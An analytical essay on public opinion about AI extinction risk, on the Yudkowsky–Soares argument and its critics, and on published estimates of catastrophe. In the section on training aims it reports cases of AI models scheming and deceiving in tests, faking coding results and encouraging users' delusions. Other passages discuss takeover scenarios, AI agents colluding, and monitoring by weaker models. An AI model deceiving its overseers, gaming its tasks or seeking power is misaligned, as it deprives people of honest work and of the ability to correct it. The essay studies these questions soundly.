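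The survey had no control group. Some people may have changed their answers because they had just spent an hour in a room full of worried people, or because they guessed what answer the speaker hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median estimate before the talk was about 50%, ten times the median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Soares was also helping to measure the effect of his own talk. The second survey came straight afterwards, so it cannot show whether the change lasted. The result makes it plausible that the full argument persuades interested newcomers, but a proper test would assign people at random to this talk or to one on another subject, and question them again months later.

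Polls give a rough idea of how views have changed among people who never go to such talks. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, and 52% in both 2023 and June 2026.

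Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came into wide use and the two open letters of 2023 came out during that period, so the trend is not enough to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the product. The figure then stayed between 50% and 52%, although the warnings continued and one became a bestselling book. However, Pew asked about daily life, and people might grow more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

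The warnings of September 2026 reached far more people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The poll also found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. With 1,277 respondents, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance. Any effect of the resignation and the 10% estimate on the public's general view of AI was small in the first two weeks.

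Support for going slower was already high before then. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in October, in which 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The "too fast" shares are almost identical, but nearly everyone in the October poll chose one of the three main answers. Some of Pew's undecided respondents would probably have said "too quickly" if they had had to choose. The comparison therefore shows no sign of a surge after September, and opinion may even have moved slightly the other way.

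### How wording changes the answer

Max Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares five American surveys that used random samples. Each found more people negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the answers people could choose from. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. When Ipsos asked in October whether AI was good or bad for society, 42% said good and 57% said bad. A writer could therefore truthfully give the share of Americans who are positive about AI as either 9% or 42%.

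People's answers also depend on whose welfare the question concerns. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that people in the same Ipsos poll split almost evenly on whether AI was good or bad for them personally (50% to 49%). Many evidently think AI does more harm to others than to themselves.

Answers to questions about extinction vary even more. In September the Quinnipiac University Poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The headline of Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the combined figure of 73%. That figure shows widespread concern, but it is not an estimate of the danger. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably be very concerned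 that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival.

Other pollsters asked for something closer to a forecast. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll in which 27% of registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll, taken within a week of the resignation at Anthropic, that let respondents choose among several levels of risk. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers a survey whose question referred to "a technology" without naming AI.

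| What people said | Share of respondents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% | The Blaze |
| Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% | YouGov |
| There is a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
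| Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | Jain |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | The Blaze |

Far fewer people expressed concern when YouGov asked whether technology "will cause" the end of the human race than when Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, even though technology includes AI. Quinnipiac's wording is much easier to agree with, and naming AI probably also brought recent news to mind. The polls took place at different times, so wording may not account for the whole gap.

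How pollsters find their respondents can affect the results as much as the question they ask. Roser left out polls of people who volunteer for online panels, because their answers can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed. Careless or joking answers like these especially inflate the figures for extreme opinions. This is a reason to be cautious about Politico's online survey, in which 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

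Extinction has become a common worry without displacing others, and it tends to rank low when pollsters ask about several dangers. The Ipsos poll found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order of concern. These results agree with what Hoes and Gilardi found two years earlier.

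### From worry to action

Jain's poll, taken in late May and early June 2026, also asked 3,008 voters which issues mattered most to them, and only 6% put AI in their top two. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but left it out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely. Perhaps they did not mean the answer literally, thought extinction was a long way off, or felt there was nothing they could do.

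Campaigners who want the public to press for regulation have to deal with this gap. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction are a poor way to mobilise the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond more readily to dangers that resemble something in their own lives. They acknowledge that they borrowed these explanations from other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI.

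An October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Together, these choices produce a ranking of all 18 messages.

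Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk did worst. The pattern held in most groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth of the six themes. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which puts existential risk last across all demographics.

The method shows which messages people prefer to others, but not whether any would lead them to act, since nobody in the test had to sign or send anything. In separate focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The test also used only three messages per theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a better-written warning of extinction might have done better than the three tested.

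Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy, and their earlier research had already pointed them towards jobs and relationships as campaign themes. But they believe the danger of extinction is real, and hope that public anger over everyday harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. If they are right, work on present harms and work on extinction can support each other, which would count against the distraction hypothesis. They also warn that a campaign about chatbots and children could produce only age limits.

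Health researchers have studied how fear affects what people do for decades. They call a message a fear appeal if it stresses the harm that will come to people who ignore its advice. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* explains that researchers still disagree about whether such messages work. Supporters point to improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour, while opponents say that frightened people become defensive and that fear appeals succeed only in rare cases.

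A 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues conditionally supports the first view. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, it found that fear appeals are particularly effective at changing attitudes, intentions and behaviour in specific circumstances. An older meta-analysis, by Witte and Allen, found that fear appeals can change behaviour as long as people believe they can avert the threat. Fear also seems to work better when people are advised to do something once, such as get vaccinated, than when they have to keep doing it.

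Parents frightened of measles can have their children vaccinated, but readers frightened of superintelligence have no comparable remedy. Forlini complained that Jacob Coxon had not said what people were supposed to do. Readers can sign a petition or vote, but either act meets Witte and Allen's condition only if they think it will make a difference. On this evidence, a warning with a credible remedy should move more people than the same warning without one, though nobody seems to have tested this with AI.

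Fear appeals also seem more effective when researchers measure opinions than when they measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination than people who saw one without.

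Climate change is a closer parallel to AI than vaccination is, because no individual can avert it alone. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One aimed to arouse negative emotions, while the control group read a passage from a literary text. All participants then gave their views on climate change and climate policy, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. They could also do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out certain numbers, and the researchers paid to have a tree planted for each page completed.

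Negative emotion raised willingness to share by 12.1% compared with the control group, more than any other method. It also appeared to reduce the number of trees people earned. Among participants who started out doubtful or uncertain about climate change, it lowered support for climate policy.

Participants may also have planted fewer trees because they ran out of patience, since the methods that reduced planting were the ones that took longest. Adjusting for time removed some of the negative effects but not all. Without that adjustment, none of the 11 methods increased planting, so the failure was not specific to fear. The safest conclusion for AI is that the spread of a warning is a poor guide to how much people will do about it. The view count on Coxon's thread, for instance, does not show how many people went on to call a representative or join a campaign.

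### The attack at Sam Altman's home

Some people blame catastrophist rhetoric for the attack at Sam Altman's home in April 2026, a kind of action that no campaigner's message test measures. The attack alone does not establish that the rhetoric caused it. Messages, writings or testimony could show that an attacker acted out of fear of AI. It would be harder to show that public warnings had created the fear, and harder still to show that the attacker would have harmed nobody without them, since people inclined to violence can find other reasons for it.

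Concern about AI is not enough to make someone violent. In September, 38% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about human survival. That share represents roughly 100 million adults, hardly any of whom have attacked anyone. Warnings could be at most one cause of violence among several.

An experiment with 10,800 participants can't rule out the possibility that warnings drive a few people to violence. If a warning had that effect on one listener in a million, the experiment would almost certainly miss it, but an audience of 100 million would produce about a hundred attackers. Police and court records would provide better evidence. Investigators could count threats against AI executives and researchers over several years, check whether the number rises after widely publicised warnings, and compare it with threats against executives in other unpopular industries.

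## The theoretical argument for catastrophe and whether it can be tested

A warning can be true whether it distracts people, frightens them or leaves them unmoved. The best-known argument that AI will kill everyone is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They are worried about superintelligence, not today's chatbots, and claim that if anyone builds it with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die.

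They give no date. They do argue that someone will build it eventually, because companies are trying to, AI can speed up AI research, and no law of physics stands in the way, as Kraus (2025) explains in a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The rest of their case comes down to three premises:

1. Training an AI system does not fix what it aims at.
2. Most of the aims it could end up with, pursued with great power, would be fatal to humans.
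3. The first failure cannot be corrected.

Because the second premise covers most aims and not all of them, the premises can at best make extinction very likely.

### Does training fix a system's aims?

Engineers train a language model by gradient descent. They start with billions of numbers, called weights, give the model text, measure how far its output is from what they want, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After months of this, the model does well on its training examples, but nobody can read the weights and tell how it will behave in other situations.

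Yudkowsky and Soares start from the logical point that many different aims can produce the same good behaviour. In the book's online supplement, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to care about red barns, or it might like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner. All of these aims lead to a red barn, but they would lead to different results if the AI became much smarter or could choose its own surroundings.

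This is correct, but it shows only that a system's aims could differ from what its developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a match is "vanishingly unlikely", based on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to reproduce, yet humans invented birth control, and most men are not eager to donate sperm. They also polled some 1,500 people online about a hypothetical offer. For one dollar, a million children would each be born with one of the respondent's chromosomes, which is genetically equivalent to having about 21,700 children. Nearly half declined. The respondents were largely Yudkowsky's Twitter followers, and the supplement advises against taking the result very seriously.

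They also offer some observations. Another page of the supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, lists cases in which AI systems did what their makers did not want. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked results on coding tasks, and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of psychotic users, although it will say that doing so is harmful when asked in the abstract. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a system can know what its makers want without acting on it. They allow that, hours into a conversation, ChatGPT may simply fail to connect what it is doing with its knowledge that this is harmful.

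The cases show that unintended behaviour remains after training, but not which aims produced it or whether the systems have stable aims.

### Would most other aims be fatal?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else, not out of hatred. In the scenario in the middle of their book, an AI called Sable covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. They also think that getting an AI's values almost right would not save anyone. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that acting nicely 95% of the time does not make an AI 95% nice. They add that a superintelligence with nearly every human value could still produce a bad future if it lacked only the taste for novelty.

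The argument for catastrophe rests on logic, supported by thought experiments. Nobody has observed a being with that much power over humans, and the nearest comparison, humanity's treatment of other species, is also an analogy.

The weak point is the word "most", because training does not pick an AI's aims at random. Most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses, but builders produce houses because they do not arrange bricks at random. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that companies first train their models on vast amounts of human writing, which plausibly gives the models human-like concepts of honesty and helpfulness early on. The essay accepts that slightly wrong aims would be dangerous in an AI that pursued long-term goals as hard as possible, but it argues that developers only need a system that follows instructions safely, which is easier to build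 and can be imperfect without disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that training may also fail to instil the aim of following instructions safely. In that case, the premise about fatal aims depends heavily on the premise about training.

The argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on AI being alien. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum about Barnett and colleagues' critique of the book, one reader noted that a single human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too, probably for ordinary selfish reasons.

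The premise also assumes that the AI would win. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Cheaper AI models could watch a stronger one for signs of plotting, companies could guard their models' weights better, and even a very intelligent system could take a long time to invent new weapons. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents with reasons to resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side either, so the agents might collude with one another.

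### Why there might be only one try

The third premise divides history into a "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and an "after", when it could. Engineers need methods that work in the second period but can test them only in the first. Yudkowsky made the same point in an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that failing on "the first really dangerous try is fatal".

Part of this argument is true by definition, since nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. But people can dispute whether methods that work on weaker systems will also work on stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they will, and they offer three more analogies in support. Faults in a space probe often show up only after launch, a nuclear reaction can run away faster than its operators can respond, and computer security has to withstand an intelligent attacker.

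*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) challenges this premise most directly. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they open by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They see no sharp line between the time before AI could take over the world and the time after. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend a long time in a similar position. During that time, they argue, engineers could find and fix faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

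Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the idea of slow progress by comparing AI to enslaved dragons, which will roast their masters once grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody can learn anything from them. But the argument can be made without the comparison. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that an AI with perhaps a 10% chance of success might try to take over early, before stronger rivals appear, and so give people a warning. An AI that could be confident of succeeding would still be in a situation that no earlier system had faced.

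Gradual progress therefore doesn't remove the final step, but it gives people more chances to prepare for it. One commenter on *The Problem*, a short version of the argument by Soares's institute, guessed that three years of work on roughly human-level AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. That guess shows why the speed of progress matters to a premise that Yudkowsky and Soares present as nearly independent of it.

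### The charge that no evidence could count against it

Barnett and colleagues object mainly to the method. In the chapter that argues for misalignment, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company and its AI, Mink, but found practically no experiments. They ask that a theory about the results of training make some testable prediction about the systems companies have already trained, though they do not demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They call a theory without such a prediction "functionally unfalsifiable".

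They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. They think human learning is a better comparison. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply, S.K. points out that societies have condemned extramarital sex just as firmly without ending it. Another reply, in the comments on Barnett and colleagues' essay, is that engineers can adjust a model's weights only through a simple scoring rule, which they often choose by seeing what works. They may be able to adjust every weight without knowing which adjustments would produce a particular aim.

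The analogy with evolution still proves less than Yudkowsky and Soares need. Evolution had no overseer who could stop it, test the result and change course, as Kraus notes, while AI companies do all three. Dog breeding is supervised, and it has produced fairly dependable temperaments. Neither evolution nor dog breeding can show how a mind much smarter than its trainers would turn out.

Another complaint is that any behaviour can be made to fit the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence of alignment, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. When some Claude models resisted attempts to make them harmful, they wrote in *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* that this was not strong evidence either, since a model with only a brittle imitation of harmlessness would also resist. Yet they count misbehaviour as evidence for the theory.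 Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is a poisoner. A poisoner might bring cookies, but nobody should believe the colleague is one without some specific sign of murderous intent.

Probability theory gives a way to check who is right. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that AI systems have alien drives and a 50% chance that training reliably makes them nice. This person expects incidents like those in the supplement with a probability of 90% if the drives are alien and 50% if the systems are nice. Seeing such incidents should raise their confidence in alien drives from 50% to 64%, and seeing none should lower it to 17%. These figures are invented, but whatever the numbers, if misbehaviour supports the theory, its absence must count against the theory to some degree.

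Both theories predict that an AI will be polite in conversation, so Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly discount that politeness as evidence. But they recommend strange, high-pressure situations as tests, so they should count good behaviour in those situations as evidence.

Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all human behaviours, so the supplement's list supports "human drives" better than alien ones. But their argument has a similar problem. People have done nearly everything, so a theory of human drives rules out very little. The supplement also mentions conversations between models that turn into gibberish, which is harder to call human but isn't obviously dangerous.

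Some of Yudkowsky's defenders credit him with foreseeing how modern AI goes wrong. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay disputes this by citing a 1998 paper in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise riding away from it, so the cyclist rode in circles. Researchers therefore knew about this kind of failure before Yudkowsky wrote about friendly AI. The example also supports only part of his premise about training, because the cyclist did what its training rewarded and the mistake was in the reward. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that even a well-chosen reward would not give a system the intended aims.

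### Two replies, and the observations that would help

One reply to the charge is that an argument can be sound before anyone can observe its conclusion, which is true. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will collapse under a load that nobody has yet put on it. But the engineer relies on laws of mechanics that others have tested on many structures. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody has a comparably tested theory of how an AI system's aims change as it becomes more capable.

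The other reply is that dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, caught AI systems plotting to kill everyone. S.K. answers that no existing model could take over or even survive without people, so one that tried would gain nothing. If so, both sides should expect a lack of plots, and it supports neither. But catastrophists who discount good behaviour in today's systems because those systems are weak also have less reason to treat misbehaviour in them as evidence about superintelligence.

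*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned* expects engineers to solve the problem step by step, but concedes that an unfalsifiable claim can still be true. Its forecast that step-by-step repair will keep working once AI could kill everyone is also untested, because every success between GPT-1 and GPT-5 came before that point.

The two sides do disagree about what will happen on the way to superintelligence, and researchers can look for that:

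| What researchers could examine | Result that would favour Yudkowsky and Soares | Result that would favour Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How models behave when they do not suspect a test | Worse than when they do | The same |
| Models with new powers, in unfamiliar situations | They pursue ends that nothing in their training suggested | They behave as their training would lead one to expect |
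| Safety methods that engineers developed on weaker models | They stop working on stronger ones | They keep working with modest repairs |
| An AI's early, failed attempt to gain power | Engineers cannot find the cause, or it happens again | Engineers find the cause and it does not recur |

Safety methods are probably the most useful thing to watch, because the third premise is about whether they carry over to more capable systems. A long run of successes should make people more confident that they do, especially if each new system is only a little more capable than the last. If AI speeds up its own development, as METR estimated it was doing at Anthropic, capabilities could increase more between rounds of testing, and each success would be weaker evidence about the next system.

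Events that depart from the Sable story would be only weak evidence against the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that the story isn't a prediction and that the outcome is easier to foresee than the path to it.

Even so, the story's picture of society is hard to believe. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI rules, and nobody suspects an AI even when a plague breaks out. Kraus called these assumptions unrealistic in 2025, and the last is even harder to believe after the alarm of September 2026.

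### What a review of the academic literature found

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for a general audience, so academic journals might contain a more rigorous version of the argument. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), of the University of Fribourg and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of scholarly publications, on 27 September 2024 for work on AI and existential risk, human extinction or uncontrollable AI. They found 233 records, including 45 duplicates. They cut the other 188 to 110 after reading the abstracts, and to 81 after reading the papers themselves. At least two of the three researchers read each of those 81.

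They found that the papers often left central terms undefined. Many writers moved from "AI" to "artificial general intelligence", roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities, without explaining what would count as one. Many also tied the loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness and assumed that machines would acquire them. One paper claimed that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality.

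This criticism largely doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares. They avoid the term "artificial general intelligence" because people disagree about what it means, and their argument doesn't require consciousness. They say a machine "wants" something in the same sense that the chess program Stockfish wants to win. Stockfish defends its pieces and sets traps, whether or not it feels anything.

Many of the papers also attached dates and probabilities to events that nobody knows how to predict. One argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another speculated that a certain kind of AI agent, built on language models, could bring the chance of existential catastrophe down to about 0.05%. Several cited a survey in which experts on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make writers look like experts on the future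 and make guesses seem precise. They have a point, but they treat the survey average like the other figures. The average measures opinion, and it can do that accurately even if the opinions turn out to be wrong.

Most strikingly, almost none of the papers considered the chips, data, money, server farms and politics that AI development depends on. They described AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing. A version of this objection can be made against Yudkowsky and Soares, because the Sable story depends on institutions that hardly react.

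The review's search took place a year before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out and nearly two years before the events of 2026. It left out blogs, forums, books and papers that companies publish themselves, although Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that such writing dominates the debate. Yudkowsky and many of his critics have published most of their arguments in such sources. The search terms favoured papers that use words such as "extinction" and "rogue", and would have missed a technical study of deceptive models that never mentioned doom. The review therefore didn't cover the best evidence for catastrophe, and its finding that the papers were speculative doesn't apply to the laboratory research.

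They also wrote as critics who describe some writers' confidence as "quasi-messianic" and want attention to move to present harms. They report their main findings with phrases such as "many papers" and "almost no contribution" instead of counts, so readers cannot tell whether "many" means 20 or 60 of the 81. But they have published the list of papers, so anyone can check.

They conclude that the futures in these papers are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize. This goes further than their evidence, because a badly argued literature doesn't make an event unlikely and leaves the reader about as uncertain as before.

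### When "if" turns into "then"

Bareis and colleagues draw on the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who complained of a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". A writer begins by saying that if a technology could do a certain thing, certain dangers would follow. A few pages later, the writer drops the "if" and discusses the dangers as though they were coming and needed action now.

The complaint fits some of the September 2026 news coverage well, since several headlines left out that Evan Hubinger's estimate was about superintelligence. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares less well, because their title includes the "if" and they give separate reasons for expecting someone to build superintelligence. They take a shortcut later in the argument, when they define superintelligence by its mental abilities and then tend to assume that those abilities will bring victory in any conflict. Kraus disputes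 that assumption.

Nordmann's complaint helps identify assumptions that a writer has stopped defending. It can't show that an assumption is false, and people often have good reason to act on a possibility, as homeowners do when they insure against fires they don't expect.

The philosopher David Thorstad wrote one of the few sceptical works among the 81. He criticised the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it exceeds humans by as much as humans exceed mice. He wrote that these are "extraordinary claims, and they should require correspondingly extraordinary evidence". He pointed to slowing progress in computer hardware, falling research productivity and the physical limits on shrinking transistors.

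METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed weakens the argument from falling productivity, at least for now. But a doubling within about a year is much less than the sustained acceleration that Thorstad discussed. He also addresses only part of the argument for extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that slow progress would be fatal too, though their third premise is much stronger if progress is sudden.

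Whether a claim is extraordinary depends on how likely it seemed before anyone looked at the evidence, which statisticians call its prior probability. To reach 50% confidence in a claim, someone who gave it a prior probability of one in 1,000 needs evidence that is 999 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while someone who gave it one in ten needs evidence that is only nine times as likely.

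People disagree about which starting point to use. No invention has ever killed everyone, which suggests a very low figure, although we could not have observed one that did. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay prefers to compare species. Early humans were more intelligent than other animals for a long time without dominating them, and then *Homo sapiens* spread across the globe with devastating effect. That comparison suggests a much higher figure, but it rests on one case, and other animals did not design or test humans. Thorstad's demand provides no basis for choosing between the comparisons.

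This objection is strongest against claims of near-certainty, which require strong evidence from almost any starting point. Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. To reach that figure from 50%, a person needs evidence that is 199 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. From 10%, the evidence has to be about 1,800 times as likely. The argument's three premises rest mainly on analogy and on logic about what is possible, which is not nearly strong enough evidence. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly argues that an AI takeover is plausible but that Yudkowsky's confidence in it is unjustified.

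Near-certainty that no catastrophe will happen also requires strong evidence. In the discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay, one participant put the chance that a single agent will overpower all others within ten years below 0.001%, and called the figure a guess. To reach 0.001% from a starting estimate of 10%, a person would need evidence that is about 11,000 times as likely if no such takeover is coming as if one is.

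## Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

The many published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, including Evan Hubinger's 10%, range from a small fraction of 1% to near-certainty. Well-known individuals have volunteered some of these estimates, and researchers have collected others through surveys and forecasting tournaments. None is calculated from the frequency of past AI catastrophes, because no such catastrophe has happened.

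### What the figures refer to

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Like Dario Amodei's 25%, this estimate has no deadline and does not necessarily refer to extinction. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* advises caution in comparing such figures, because people define doom differently, consider different time periods and attach different conditions.

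A person's p(doom) can double depending on whether it assumes that superintelligence will exist. Someone who sees a 50% chance that superintelligence will exist this century, and a 20% chance that it would then kill everyone, could give 20% with that assumption or 10% without it.

People also interpret the same estimate differently. Axios reported in September 2026 that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor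 write that this bewildered experts, and that they themselves would reserve the label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

### The tournament of 2022

The most thorough attempt to collect estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its organisers recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

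Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on the task and could win prizes for accuracy on questions due to be settled in 2024 and 2030. A correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded, so for the distant questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. This encourages accuracy if effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they expect one another to make that effort. If there is little evidence to find, the safest way to win is to guess what everyone else will say.

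The AI experts and the superforecasters gave very different answers:

| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.25% | Close to 0% |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| 75th percentile | 12% | 1% |

The organisers had hoped participants would persuade one another, but reported that "few minds were changed". In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for questions, answerable by 2030, that would do most to change their minds. The worried participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical ones, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

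Their reasons help explain the gap. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports that the worried group was swayed by cases of a more intelligent species wiping out a less intelligent one, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to come slowly. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Because these differences concern how people reason about the future in general, a new fact about AI may do little to settle them.

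### Who was right about the near future?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this question and three about tests of language models, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

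These misses are a reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% less, because expecting slow progress makes extinction by 2100 seem less likely. But someone could have predicted the gold medal and still expected engineers to keep such systems under control. The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as bioweapons and renewable energy. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple forecast that nothing would change. The Institute found practically no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the long-term risks.

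People who worry about AI catastrophe can also make accurate short-term forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group in which three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that highly capable AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. The group's median forecasts on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is evidence against the idea that people alarmed about AI have unrealistic expectations for the next year, but their longer-term forecasts remain untested.

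The tournament ended just before ChatGPT appeared, so its medians reflect opinion in 2022. More of its questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who answer questions roughly every month. In one early result, the experts predicted on average that 23% of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario for AI progress best matched events. This at first looked like a 23% probability of rapid progress by 2030, but readers of the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the difference, and the Institute corrected its report. Every expert could have answered 23% while being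 certain that most of the panel would choose another scenario. The figure also concerns only the speed of progress and does not estimate the danger.

### Surveys of AI researchers

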